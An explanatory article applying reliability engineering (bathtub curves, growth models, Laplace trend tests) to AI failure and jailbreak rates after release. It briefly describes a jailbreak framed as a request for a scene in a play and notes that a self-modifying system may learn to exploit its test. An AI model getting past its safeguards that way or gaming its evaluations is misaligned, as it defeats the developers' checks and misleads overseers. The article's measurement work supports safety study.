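# Do AI Failure Rates Follow an Infant Mortality Curve After Release?

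## What is an infant mortality curve, and could an AI model have one?

In reliability engineering, infant mortality is the early period of a product's life, when its failure rate starts high and then falls. Engineers borrowed the phrase from actuaries, whose figures for human deaths follow the same pattern near birth. A hard drive with a bad part tends to fail in its first weeks or months, and one that lasts longer will probably run for years.

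AI failures include a chatbot inventing a refund policy, a driverless car stopping in the middle of a junction, and somebody finding a wording that gets a model to explain what its developer trained it to refuse. Whether such failures become less frequent in the months after release matters to anyone deciding when to adopt a system and how closely to watch it. If they do, waiting a while is an easy way to reduce risk. Waiting helps little if every update brings new faults or if attackers learn faster than defenders.

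Some writers have already applied the hardware curve to AI. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, assigns early failures to design and development, random failures to normal operation, and wear-out failures to the period when the training data no longer matches the world. It gives an example for each phase (Microsoft's chatbot Tay, a fatal Uber test-car crash, YouTube's narrowing recommendations) but no failure rates, so the comparison is only an analogy. It is also a slightly odd one, because it puts most of the early phase before release, when customers aren't yet using the system. Whether the analogy holds depends on why the failure rate falls in hardware.

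### The hazard rate and the bathtub

"Failure rate" is a loose term. The exact one is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a unit which has not yet failed fails now. Schroeder and Gibson, in *Disk failures in the real world*, give the standard definition:

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

Here F(t) is the share of units that have failed by age t, f(t) is the rate at which that share is growing, and 1 − F(t) is the share still working. Suppose a company puts 1,000 drives into service, 900 still work at the start of the thirteenth month, and 9 fail during that month. The hazard for the month is 9/900, or 1%, because the denominator excludes the 100 drives that had already failed.

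The failure rate of many products follows a bathtub-shaped curve as they age. NIST, the US standards agency, describes three parts of the curve in *Assessing Product Reliability*. The rate starts high and falls quickly, typically for several weeks to a few months. It then stays roughly level for most of the product's life, and finally climbs as materials wear out. *Effect of marital status on death rates. Part 2* (2015), a paper on human mortality that uses hard drives as a comparison, reports that about 5% of drives failed per year in the first year and a half, 1.4% in the next year and a half, and 12% after that.

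The usual formula for a hazard that changes with age is the Weibull form:

h(t) = (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1)

The scale parameter η is the age by which about 63% of units have failed. The shape parameter β determines whether the failure rate falls, stays constant or rises with age.

- With β below 1 the hazard falls with age. At β = 0.5, a four-month-old unit has half the hazard of a one-month-old unit.
- With β equal to 1 the exponent is zero and the hazard is 1/η at every age, so a used unit is as good as a new one.
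- With β above 1 the hazard rises. NIST's example is a car fuel pump with β = 1.5 and η = 8,000 hours. At 800 hours of use a year, about 30% of the pumps fail within five years.

A single Weibull curve only ever goes one way, so a full bathtub takes several of them joined together. A claim of infant mortality amounts to a claim that β is below 1 early on. (Textbooks disagree about the letters, and some software swaps them, so it is worth checking which one is the shape.)

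### Why the rate falls although nothing improves

When a hardware failure rate falls over time, the main reason is usually that the weak units fail first and leave the strong ones in use. A falling curve therefore doesn't necessarily mean that individual units are getting better.

Suppose 10% of the units in a population are defective and fail at a constant rate of 0.5 a month, while the other 90% are sound and fail at a constant rate of 0.01 a month. The population's initial hazard is the weighted average, 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059 a month. After six months, only e^(−3), or about 5%, of the defective units are still running, compared with 94% of the sound ones. Defective units now make up about 0.6% of the survivors, and the hazard has fallen to about 0.013 a month.

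| Age in months | Defective share of survivors | Hazard per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.059 |
| 1 | 6.4% | 0.041 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.022 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.013 |
| 12 | 0.03% | 0.010 |

The hazard has dropped by more than three quarters even though no unit has improved. More generally, the bathtub curve describes a whole population of products, and individual products don't have to follow it, according to an article in the reliability magazine HotWire.

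Manufacturers exploit this with burn-in, which means running units before sale so that the weak ones fail in the factory. In the example above, a new unit has a 4.8% chance of failing in the buyer's first month. If the maker first runs every unit for six months, the chance drops to 1.2%, but out of 1,000 units the maker loses about 95 defective ones and 52 sound ones. To avoid waiting six months, makers raise the temperature or voltage so that the same failures come sooner. NIST calculates that raising the temperature from 25°C to 125°C makes one common class of failure happen 133 times faster, which would shorten the six months to about 33 hours. A different failure mechanism can have a very different factor, so a burn-in that catches one defect may do little to catch another.

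### Plenty of hardware does not follow the curve

Hard drives are the textbook example of an infant mortality curve, but even they don't reliably show one. Schroeder and Gibson collected replacement records for about 100,000 disks at supercomputing sites and internet companies. They found no significant infant mortality. Replacement rates rose steadily with age, starting years before wear-out was expected.

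The storage company Backblaze has a longer record of drive failures. According to its *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?*, the company's 2013 fleet came closest to a true bathtub curve. By 2025, with about 317,000 drives, the early peak in failures had disappeared. Drives in their first year failed at about 1.3% a year, roughly the same rate as the whole fleet, and the highest rate was 4.25%, at ten years and three months. Some of the change may be due to handling rather than the drives themselves, because in the early years Backblaze bought consumer drives and removed them from their casings, which risked knocking them before they were used.

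*US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* found even flatter curves for submarine parts, with no relation between age and reliability for most of the components studied. This is partly because the analysts treated very slight upward slopes as flat, reasoning that a part would take 33 years to go from failing at 10% a year to failing at 20%. That seems reasonable for planning maintenance.

Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman (2003), in *A critical look at the bathtub curve*, also object on theoretical grounds that a practical hazard function is unlikely to be falling at age zero, and they urge care with burn-in for that reason. The example with defective units assumes the early fall they doubt, because it gives those units their full failure rate from the first instant. A real flaw may need time to grow into a failure. The rate would then rise briefly before it fell, and a burn-in that was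 too short could leave customers with units just reaching their highest failure rate.

So infant mortality is something to look for in the data of a given product. It is a poor default assumption even for machines.

### A model version has no weak copies

Weak units cannot explain early failures in an AI model, because copies of the model do not differ. A developer trains a model once, which fixes its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and then runs as many copies as customers need. A version is one fixed combination of weights, standing instructions, filters and tools, and it is the same in every copy. Its answers may vary from run to run because the software picks words partly at random, but no copy is more prone to error than another, so burn-in cannot weed out weak ones. Running a thousand copies for a month before release may well reveal faults, but every copy would have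 them, and discarding the copies that happened to fail would not make the rest more reliable.

Every copy of a model version has the same flaws, so the nearest hardware parallel is a bad batch. One of Schroeder and Gibson's sites had 11,000 drives replaced in October 2006 after the lubricant inside them broke down. For this reason, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that when AI agents (models that act through software tools) work in a team, those built on the same model tend to fail together, so an engineer cannot multiply their separate failure probabilities as if they were independent.

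Companies do, however, often build different products on the same weights, with different instructions and tools, and some of those products are bound to be worse than others. If the bad ones shut down early, the failure rate among the remaining products would fall, as in traditional infant mortality, but that wouldn't show whether any one product gets safer.

For a single AI system, then, a fall in the failure rate has to come from somewhere else.

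Repair is the most obvious way an AI model could come to have an infant mortality curve. Pan and colleagues count retraining, a revised policy or a tighter check on the system's actions as repairs. If a developer fixes faults as they appear, the faults that cause the most failures will tend to be found and removed first. The failure rate would then fall, much as it does when the weak units in a batch of hardware fail early and drop out. This depends on someone making the repairs, because a fault in a model, unlike a failed drive, stays in service and keeps causing failures until it is fixed.

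**Users can also learn.** Jalote and Murphy (2004), in *Reliability Growth in Software Products*, studied Microsoft products and found that the rate at which customers reported failures fell after release even without repairs. People learned which commands caused trouble and avoided them, and they updated drivers and other programs that clashed with the new one. For a programming tool that the authors call Product A, they fitted this formula, where i is the number of months since purchase:

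failures per month = 0.04 × 0.4^i + 0.008

New customers averaged 0.048 failures a month at first, 0.024 after one month, and eventually about 0.008. The average across all customers fell more slowly because new customers kept arriving, and in the sixth month after release it was still about twice the final level. A fast-selling product can therefore look less reliable than it is for customers who have used it for a while.

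These numbers come from product support calls, and the authors assume that customers reported a constant share of their failures. But people who have hit the same bug three times may stop calling, which could explain some of the measured fall. The authors also treat the effect of patches as negligible, based on an informal estimate that under 1% of users downloaded them.

The same thing could happen with a chatbot. If lawyers who catch it inventing court cases stop asking it for them, failures per user fall even though the model hasn't changed.

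Attackers may find fewer new tricks over time because they have already discovered the easy ones, or because they have moved on to a newer model that is more prestigious to break. But unless the developer has blocked the old tricks, they all still work, and the system is no harder to break than before.

### First failures and repeated failures

Another limit of the hazard rate is that it describes the time until a unit fails for good, whereas an AI service can give a wrong answer and then answer somebody else a second later. NIST calls it incorrect to speak of hazard rates for systems that people repair and keep running. A glossary from the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, allows the term "failure rate" for both kinds of system but defines it differently for each. It means the expected number of failures per unit of time for a system that stays in service, and the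 hazard rate for one that does not.

Failure intensity measures how often a running system fails at a given age. The intensity m(t) is the slope of M(t), the average number of failures a system has had by age t. If a service has had 40 failures by the end of its second month and 50 by the end of its third, its intensity in the third month was about 10 failures a month. NIST notes that the failure intensity of repaired systems can also follow a bathtub curve.

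Confusing the two leads to mistakes. Schroeder and Gibson also examine a hazard rate for the time between disk replacements, where the clock restarts at every replacement. If that rate falls, a failure in the next hour becomes less likely the longer the system has gone without one. Failures then come in clusters, but the system may not be improving with age. A service whose outages cluster could show this kind of falling hazard while its yearly number of outages rises.

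Both quantities are useful for AI. The hazard rate can describe the time from a model's release until someone first breaks its safeguards, because this is a first-failure time. Intensity is the better measure for the number of wrong answers per week.

### Errors, exploits and incidents

"Failure" also covers largely unrelated events. In the basic sense, a *failure* is any event in which a system does not do what it is meant to do under its stated conditions of use. Most failures are errors in ordinary use that nobody was trying to cause. An *exploit* is a working method for deliberately making a system fail. The best-known kind for language models is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. An *incident* is a failure or exploit in real use that someone has recorded, usually because it did harm or could have.

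Air Canada's chatbot, one of Pan and colleagues' examples, gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The error was ordinary, but it became an incident because the customer took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, which published a decision in 2024. Nobody knows how many other customers got a wrong answer and paid without disputing it.

The three rates can easily move in different directions. Suppose a developer halves its chatbot's error rate in a year during which use triples. The chatbot now makes 50% more errors, and there are probably more incidents too, since journalists and lawyers have also learned what to look for. The number of known exploits depends on how many people are looking for them and has no fixed link to either figure. Even in hardware, the number of failures depends on who counts them. Schroeder and Gibson mention a disk maker that found nothing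 wrong with 43% of the disks its customers had returned as faulty.

### Three clocks and four shapes

A failure rate also needs a denominator, and three are sensible for AI. Calendar time is the easiest to get. The amount of use is better for ordinary errors, and Pan and colleagues suggest measuring it in miles, hours spent on tasks, or calls to software tools. For exploits, the denominator should be the hours people spend searching for them, because a system that nobody attacks will yield no exploits, however weak it is.

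Whether an AI model's failure rate rises or falls after release can depend on whether failures are counted per month, per task or per hour of testing. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 serious errors on 1 million tasks in its first month and 2,000 on 4 million tasks in its third. Its monthly failure rate has doubled, but its failure rate per task has halved. Or suppose testers find 10 exploits in 100 hours of work in the first month and 20 in 1,000 hours in the second. The monthly count has doubled, but each exploit now takes an average of 50 hours to find, up from 10.

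On any of these clocks the rate after release could take one of four broad shapes.

1. It could fall, as the infant mortality picture predicts. For AI that would mean that repair, or one of the other two causes, is winning.
2. It could stay flat, which is what to expect of an unchanged version doing the same mix of work for people who have already learned its quirks.
3. It could fall with resets, dropping after each release and jumping when a new version arrives with new faults.
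4. It could rise, because attackers get better or because the work people bring drifts away from what the model learned. The second of these is the closest thing AI has to wear.

Resets have a precedent in hardware. *Disk Infant Mortality in Large Storage Systems* describes a "cohort effect" in which an operator replaces many disks at once and the whole system returns to the high failure rate of new disks. The OECD.AI post may be describing something similar with its "multiple, sequential and partly overlapped" bathtub curves. The jump in failure rate could be larger for AI because an update changes every copy at once.

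### How much data it takes

Telling these shapes apart requires many failures, not just many systems under observation. The precision of an estimated rate improves with the square root of the number of failures, so halving the error takes four times as many. NIST gives the example that a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. Estimating the curve also requires enough failures at every age. In the earlier example of a population with 10% defective units, estimating each month's rate to within about 10% requires about 100 failures a month. That would take about 2,100 units for the first month and about 9,600 for the seventh, because so few units are failing by then.

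Some units are still working when a study ends, so the analyst knows only that they lasted at least until then. Statisticians call this right censoring. Leaving these units out makes a product's lifetimes look shorter than they are. Censoring also occurs when Backblaze retires drives that still work, or when an AI developer replaces a version before anyone has seen how its failure rate changes with age. Standard methods can account for this, but they require a record of when each unit entered and left service.

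Pan and colleagues looked for public field data on AI agents that linked each failure to the amount of use and the exact version, and found none. They mention a registry of agent incidents, which they consider useful for looking up cases but not for estimating failure rates. Better data exist for driverless cars because California requires companies testing them to report the miles driven and each time a car dropped out of self-driving mode.

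## How is a failure rate modelled when faults are being repaired?

Engineers use software reliability growth models, which treat a program as a set of faults that shrinks as people find and fix them. A fault, or defect in the program, can exist for years without causing a failure. According to Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* (2024), a failure is observed only when a developer has made a coding mistake, a user supplies an input that triggers it, and the effect travels far enough through the system for somebody to see it. Most growth models leave out these details and give each fault a weekly probability of being discovered.

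### A shrinking stock of faults

In Jelinski and Moranda's 1972 model, a program starts with N faults, each of which causes failures at the same rate φ, and programmers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure. After k repairs the failure rate is φ(N − k), so it stays constant between repairs and drops by φ at each one.

Goel and Okumoto later smoothed out the staircase. Let a be the expected number of faults at release and m(t) the expected number that users have found by time t. That leaves a − m(t) faults, and each comes to light at rate b:

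dm/dt = b(a − m(t))

The remaining stock shrinks in proportion to its own size, so it decays exponentially. Starting from m(0) = 0, the solution is:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

The failure intensity is the slope of this curve, abe^(−bt). Actual counts vary around the curve according to a Poisson process, the standard description of events that occur independently at a given average rate.

Suppose a program has 40 faults at release and b is 0.1 a week. The intensity starts at 40 × 0.1 = 4 failures a week. By week 10 about 14.7 faults remain and the intensity is 1.47. By week 20 it is 0.54, and users have found about 35 of the 40. If nobody repaired anything, the 40 faults would keep causing 4 failures a week.

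### The same first weeks, different forecasts

*A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) cites engineering experience and a NASA study to support the view that programs have many faults that seldom cause failures and a few that often do. This is why early repairs reduce the failure rate more than later ones.

Musa and Okumoto's model of 1984 captures this. Each Goel–Okumoto repair removes the same amount from the intensity (0.1 a week in the example), but each Musa–Okumoto repair removes the same percentage. If λ is the intensity and each failure leads to a repair that cuts it by a fraction of about θ, then λ falls at a rate of θλ². Solving that gives:

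λ(t) = λ0/(1 + λ0θt)

where λ0 is the intensity at release.

A third option is the power law, λ(t) = (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1). *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes it as widely used for event intensity. The power law has the same form as the Weibull hazard, so reliability grows if β is below 1.

The table compares the 40-fault example with a Musa–Okumoto curve (λ0 = 4, θ = 0.043) and a power-law curve (β = 0.5), both chosen to match the example's intensity at week 10.

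| Model | Failures per week, week 10 | Week 20 | Week 52 | Total by week 52 | Total in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto | 1.47 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 40 | 40 |
| Musa–Okumoto | 1.47 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 53 | no limit |
| Power law | 1.47 | 1.04 | 0.65 | 67 | no limit |

The Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto curves both give a total of about 35 failures by week 20, so a developer could hardly tell them apart from the data up to then. But over the next 32 weeks, Goel–Okumoto predicts about 5 more failures and Musa–Okumoto about 19. Past comparisons don't settle which model is better. *Interval Approach to Testing Software* (1994) reports one in which the two best models were Musa–Okumoto and an earlier model of Musa's with the same exponential shape as Goel–Okumoto.

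*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) describes an argument by Bishop that gives an upper limit on failure intensity without assuming a particular curve. A fault with failure rate λ has a probability of e^(−λt) of remaining undetected until time t, so it contributes λe^(−λt) to the expected intensity. This contribution reaches its maximum of 1/(et) when λ = 1/t, because more frequent faults have probably been removed by then and rarer ones add little. A program that started with N faults therefore has an expected intensity of at most N/(et), whatever their individual rates. For 40 faults, the limit is 0.74 failures a week at week 20 and 0.28 at week 52.

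Bishop's limit requires a known number of faults, repairs that work without affecting other faults, and steady use. Under the last two conditions, the expected failure rate can only fall. If the observed rate rises by more than chance would explain, at least one of those two conditions doesn't hold.

### A jailbreak is not a line of code

Counting faults requires a definition of a fault. Ordinary programs have specifications, and a failure is a departure from them. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that language models have no such explicit specification. Even when everyone agrees that an answer is wrong, the fault may have no particular location in the model, because the same weights also produce the right answers.

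Suppose somebody gets a model to explain a forbidden procedure by asking for it as a scene in a play. The model learned the procedure in training, and further training taught it to refuse certain kinds of requests. It answers this one because the request is different enough from those, not because a line of code makes an exception for plays. The developer can filter out that wording or train the model to refuse similar ones, but the information will probably still be in the weights, and another wording may elicit it.

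It is unclear how many faults that makes, so a = 40 is hard to interpret. If every successful wording is a fault, the number is practically unlimited. If the fault is the underlying weakness, nobody knows how far it extends until after the repair.

Retraining an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, can likewise block an exploit without removing the underlying weakness. An adversarial image is a picture with small changes calculated to make the classifier get it wrong. In *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), retrained classifiers recognized the old adversarial images almost as well as ordinary pictures. But an attacker who could inspect the retrained classifier could calculate new changes, some of which still fooled it.

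How well retraining works also varies a lot. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* tested it on three classifiers with the same architecture, using patterns that fool a classifier when added to almost any image. After five rounds of retraining, the share of eye scans that fooled the classifier fell from 70.2% to 13.1%. For chest X-rays it fell from 81.7% to 46.7%, and by then the classifier was labelling most of the images as normal. For skin lesions, the share barely changed.

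### Repairs that add faults

Some growth models allow for bad repairs. Suppose each repair leaves an average of r faults behind, either because it missed part of the old fault or because it created a new one. The stock then shrinks at a rate of b(1 − r) instead of b, and the intensity becomes:

λ(t) = abe^(−b(1−r)t)

If r is 0.2 in the 40-fault example, the intensity at week 20 is 0.81 instead of 0.54, and the eventual total is 50 faults instead of 40. If r is 1, every repair replaces one fault with another, so the intensity never falls, and if r is above 1, the intensity rises.

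For AI models, r could be fairly high, since retraining to fix one fault can change unrelated behavior. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) cites research in which changes to a model's version or settings broke behavior that had been stable. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of failures reported by users of open-source models, found that new optimization techniques brought new kinds of failure. It also found that the share of reports caused by software defects rose from 4.7% to 26.5% as developers solved the easy configuration problems. This rise doesn't necessarily mean that defects became more common, because their share would also grow if other problems declined.

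### Changing use and bursts of discovery

The curves also assume steady use if time is measured by the calendar. Suppose use of the 40-fault program doubles at week 10. Failures jump from 1.47 to 2.94 a week, although the program is no worse. The extra use also exposes the remaining faults sooner, so by week 20 the intensity is 0.40, lower than it would have been with steady use. Musa avoided this problem by measuring execution time, the time a program spends running.

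Counting use rather than weeks doesn't help if people start using the system for something else. Reliability engineers call the mix of inputs and their frequencies the operational profile. If a chatbot has answered refund questions for six months, its refund faults may have been repaired, but that is little evidence of how it will handle medical questions. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, consider this a bigger problem for AI than for ordinary software, because an AI algorithm's performance depends more on its surroundings.

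Discoveries also aren't always independent. People share the jailbreaks they find, and one working trick can lead to others, so new ones are likely to come in bursts. Bursts make an estimated trend less certain than a Poisson model would indicate. If the variance of monthly counts is three times what a Poisson process predicts (roughly what Pan and colleagues found for one company's driverless cars), the margin of error should be about 1.7 times as wide.

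In a more elaborate model, one failure raises the chance of another. Zheng and colleagues describe a version for a simulated driverless car, in which a failure to detect an object can trigger a failure to locate it. Their version predicted errors more accurately than ordinary Poisson models. A similar model might suit jailbreaks, although one jailbreak would lead to others through people copying one another.

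### Errors that repair never removes

All three growth curves eventually approach zero, which seems too optimistic for AI. Bastani and Chen (1990), in *Assessment of the reliability of AI programs*, added what they called intrinsic faults to the Musa–Okumoto model. These are limits of the method itself. A route planner that relies on a rule of thumb, for example, will sometimes choose a poor route even if its code has no bugs. As Hong and colleagues describe it, the proposal combines two independent Poisson processes, one with a declining rate and one with a constant rate c:

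λ(t) = λ0/(1 + λ0θt) + c

*On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) models the failures of planning software, such as a program that might choose a combat aircraft's route. It measures failures per mission instead of per week and uses two constant rates, one for poor plans and one for late plans. A faster computer would reduce the late plans but not the poor ones. A constant rate is easy to estimate. If poor plans turn up on missions 2, 8 and 25 of a test, the estimate is 3/25, or about one mission in eight.

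In this model, programmers fix bugs only during testing, so the failure rate declines only then. Once the software is in service, every failure rate is constant.

The constant part sets a floor under the failure rate. With a floor of 1 failure a week, the 40-fault program would fall from 5 failures a week at release to 2.47 at week 10 and 1.54 at week 20, before levelling off near 1. This looks like the first two parts of a bathtub curve, and it probably describes a chatbot better than a curve that falls to zero.

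It takes a long time to tell whether a failure rate has a floor or keeps declining slowly. Goel–Okumoto with a floor of 0.4 gives 0.94 failures a week at week 20 and 0.42 at week 52. The Musa–Okumoto curve in the table has no floor and gives 0.90 and 0.40. The two curves separate clearly only in the second year, by which time the developer may well have replaced the model.

A replacement that uses a different method could lower the floor, since intrinsic faults belong to a particular method. Progress seems uneven. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that many of its reliability measures had improved only slightly across model releases, and that progress was slower on open-ended tasks than in a closed simulation.

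### A classifier retrained under attack

In *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024) fitted growth models to an AI system under repair, an image classifier that they repeatedly attacked and retrained. *Application of reliability and resilience models to machine learning* (Faddi, 2023) describes this setup as a game in which one side tries to maximize the number of failures and the other tries to minimize it.

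The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small color images in ten categories. According to Zheng and colleagues, who include the results in a public repository, the procedure went like this:

1. Train the classifier on 50,000 images until it reaches a set accuracy, such as 70%.
2. Use the other 10,000 to make adversarial images by two standard methods, with the strength of the changes drawn at random from 0 to 1.
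3. Mix altered and clean images, and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
4. Retrain the classifier on the mixture and attack it again, for about 30 rounds.

The growth models estimate ω, the number of failures that endless testing would reveal, and h, the chance of finding each remaining failure in a given round. If h is constant, the expected number of failures found after t rounds is ω(1 − (1 − h)^t), which is the Goel–Okumoto model with rounds in place of continuous time. The researchers also tried versions in which h changes from round to round and depends on recorded conditions (covariates), such as attack strength, the mix of the two methods and the retraining learning rate.

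The models were fitted to 90% of the data and used to predict the rest. Models with covariates tracked the misclassifications more accurately than models without covariates. Accuracy dropped when the attacks began, then recovered and improved with retraining.

So the method can describe an AI system under repair, but the result is limited as evidence about deployed systems. Holding back 10% of about 30 rounds leaves only around three to check a forecast against. A fixed ω is also an odd assumption when the attacker can make new adversarial images every round. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, the strongest changes would ruin the picture, so some of the "failures" may be images that nobody could recognize. Perhaps most importantly, the classifier was trained against the same two attack methods that were later used to test it, while real attackers can switch to other methods.

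### Retraining as a repair

Pan and colleagues nevertheless argue that engineers can start with the statistical methods they already have. They would log retraining and other repairs by version, then compare the failure record before and after each one. That comparison has to allow for the existing trend. In the 40-fault example, routine repairs alone reduce the intensity by 63% between weeks 10 and 20, so a retraining in week 15 that had no effect could easily appear to have worked.

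They also say several old terms need new meanings. In a hardware test, stress might mean heat or voltage, but for AI it can mean reworded questions, unbalanced training data or malicious web pages. A correct answer reached by unsound reasoning has to count as a failure, while declining to answer for lack of evidence counts as a success. (A developer who adopted that definition halfway through a product's life would create a jump in the measured failure rate, so the definition needs to stay fixed.) A change to the model, its instructions or its tools can also invalidate earlier test results, and the developer then has to retest whatever the change affects.

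The failure rate is harder to model when a system modifies itself. Pan and colleagues would treat every change such a system keeps as a repair and have someone test it independently, because a higher score may mean only that the system has learned to exploit the test.

Hong and colleagues make the case for the older methods with a formula that separates the system from its surroundings. Troublesome events of several types, such as attacks, bad data and unfamiliar objects, arrive at rates λ₁(t), λ₂(t) and so on. Each type has a probability p₁, p₂ and so on of causing a failure. The failure intensity is the sum:

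λ(t) = λ₁(t)p₁ + λ₂(t)p₂ + …

Retraining is a repair because it lowers the probability that an input causes a failure. But the failure rate also depends on how often such inputs arrive, which can change without a repair. If 1,000 people a week try to jailbreak a chatbot and 2% succeed, there are 20 failures a week. If 700 of them lose interest and the success rate stays at 2%, there are 6.

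## How can one tell a safer system from one that fewer people are attacking?

A drop in the number of attackers can look like a gain in safety, and the developer's own count is less informative still, because it includes only the jailbreaks that somebody reports:

reports per week = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that people report

The number of reported failures depends on how many attacks people try, what share of them succeed, and what share of the successes get reported. Only the success rate depends on how safe the system is. Reports can fall while that rate stays the same, for example when people keep a working trick to themselves or sell it. Small counts also vary by chance, so a drop may not reflect any real change.

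### The Laplace test

The usual check for a real fall is the Laplace test, which compares the average date of the events with the midpoint of the record. At a constant rate the events scatter evenly, so their average date should be near the middle. If the rate is falling, more of them come early and the average comes before the middle. For n events in a record of length T:

U = (mean event time − T/2) / (T√(1/(12n)))

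The denominator is the standard error of the mean. A single date picked at random from a period of length T has a standard deviation of T/√12, and averaging n of them divides that by √n. At a constant rate, U follows the standard normal curve closely, even with as few as three events according to a rule of thumb given by Kvaløy and Lindqvist (1998), in *TTT-based tests for trend in repairable systems data*. It then lies outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time, so a U below −1.96 indicates a decline at the 95% level. (NIST uses the opposite sign, so that a high value means improvement.)

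Suppose users report twelve jailbreaks of a model, in weeks 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 15, 19 and 24 of a 26-week record.

1. The twelve times add up to 102, so their mean is 8.5 weeks.
2. The midpoint is 13 weeks, so the mean is 4.5 weeks early.
3. The denominator is 26 × √(1/144), or 2.17.
4. U is −4.5/2.17 = −2.08, a significant decline.

This assumes that the analyst fixed the 26 weeks in advance. If the record instead ends at the latest event, Kvaløy and Lindqvist's version of the test leaves that event out, because its date sets the end of the record.

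The test is designed to detect a trend in one direction, so it can miss a full bathtub curve. If the rate falls and later rises by a similar amount, the average date stays near the middle and U stays near zero.

The Laplace test can also miss a fall in the failure rate that happens very early. NIST gives the example of a prototype that failed ten times in 1,500 hours, with three of the failures in the first 43 hours. The test statistic, U, is −1.33, and chance alone would produce a value that low about 9% of the time. With the Military Handbook test, which suits power-law declines and gives the earliest failures more weight, the probability is about 1.1%. Analysts looking for infant mortality have good reason to prefer the second test because infant mortality is an early fall, provided they choose the test before seeing the data.

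### Counting search hours instead of weeks

Suppose people in the jailbreak example searched for a total of 100 hours a week during the first eight weeks and 25 hours a week after that. The whole record then covers 800 + 18 × 25 = 1,250 search hours. The jailbreak in week 5 came at 500 hours, and the one in week 12 came at 800 + 4 × 25 = 900 hours. The twelve jailbreaks came at 100, 100, 200, 300, 400, 500, 700, 825, 900, 975, 1,075 and 1,200 hours.

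Measured in hours of searching, the jailbreaks occurred at a mean of 606 hours, close to the 625-hour midpoint of the search. Dividing the difference by 104 (1,250/12) gives a Laplace trend statistic, U, of −0.18, so the decline disappears. Searchers needed about 114 hours per jailbreak in the first eight weeks and 90 hours afterwards. Jailbreaks became less frequent because people were trying less, not because the model was harder to break.

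Often an analyst has only monthly totals. The correction is then to divide each month's count by that month's exposure, or to build the exposure into the model. Pan and colleagues do the latter for driverless cars:

expected failures in month t = e^(α + βt) × exposure in month t

Here α sets the starting rate, and the rate per unit of exposure is multiplied by e^β each month. If e^β is 0.95, that rate falls by 5% a month, however much the use of the system grows.

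Hours of search aren't all equivalent, though, because some searchers are more skilled than others. In *Milk or Wine*, a study of security holes in the OpenBSD operating system, Ozment and Schechter note that discovery rates should be adjusted for both effort and skill, but vulnerability reports record neither. The significant decline they found was over calendar time. Differences in skill can be very large. IT Brief UK reports an OpenAI test in which the company's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human participants in 13%. A developer that switches from human to automated attackers partway through a record needs to count their search time separately.

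The definition of a jailbreak also has to stay fixed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release in June 2026. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, so the count for launch week depends on whose definition an analyst accepts.

Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The scale would help with such disputes. But part of the score is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, so the count of severe jailbreaks could fall as those tools improve, even if the model doesn't change. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would score 0 today because every scanner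 detects it.

### Clustered events

The Laplace test assumes that one event doesn't make another more likely. Jailbreaks violate this assumption when people copy one another, and Kvaløy and Lindqvist warn that the test can be strongly misleading for events that don't follow a Poisson process. In the example, suppose the two reports in week 1 were variants of the same trick. If the analyst counts them as one event, eleven events remain, their mean is 9.2 weeks, and U on the calendar clock shrinks to −1.69, so the decline is no longer significant.

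Ozment and Schechter handled clusters by merging closely related flaws found within a few days of each other. Some outside suppliers released fixes in bundles without enough detail to separate them, so Ozment and Schechter had to count each bundle as one flaw. They note that this could make the system seem to be running out of flaws faster than it was.

The alternative is to keep every report and widen the error bars. The analyst fits a trend, squares the gap between each month's actual and expected count, and divides the result by the expected count. The sum of these values, divided by the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters, is the dispersion, which is about 1 for a Poisson process. Monthly counts of 0, 9, 1, 0, 8 and 0 average 3. If the expected count is 3 every month, the dispersion is 92/(3 × 5), or about 6.1, and the error bars should be √6.1, or about 2.5, times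 as wide.

Much milder clustering is enough to matter. With a dispersion of 2, roughly what Pan and colleagues measured for Waymo's driverless cars, U in the jailbreak example would go from −2.08 to −1.47. *A Power Comparison of Robust Tests for Monotonic Trends in Recurrent Events* (Yue, 2018) compares trend tests designed to be robust when the Poisson assumption fails.

### Reports still to come

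Recent months look safer than they were because some of their failures haven't been reported yet. Suppose people find 40 jailbreaks every month and report 20 of them that month, 12 the next month and 8 the month after. At the end of month six, the recorded counts by month of discovery are 40, 40, 40, 40, 32 and 20.

With each event placed in the middle of its month, U is −2.46, which indicates a statistically significant decline even though the rate never changed. With only 10 jailbreaks a month, U would have been −1.23, so collecting more data makes the false result more convincing.

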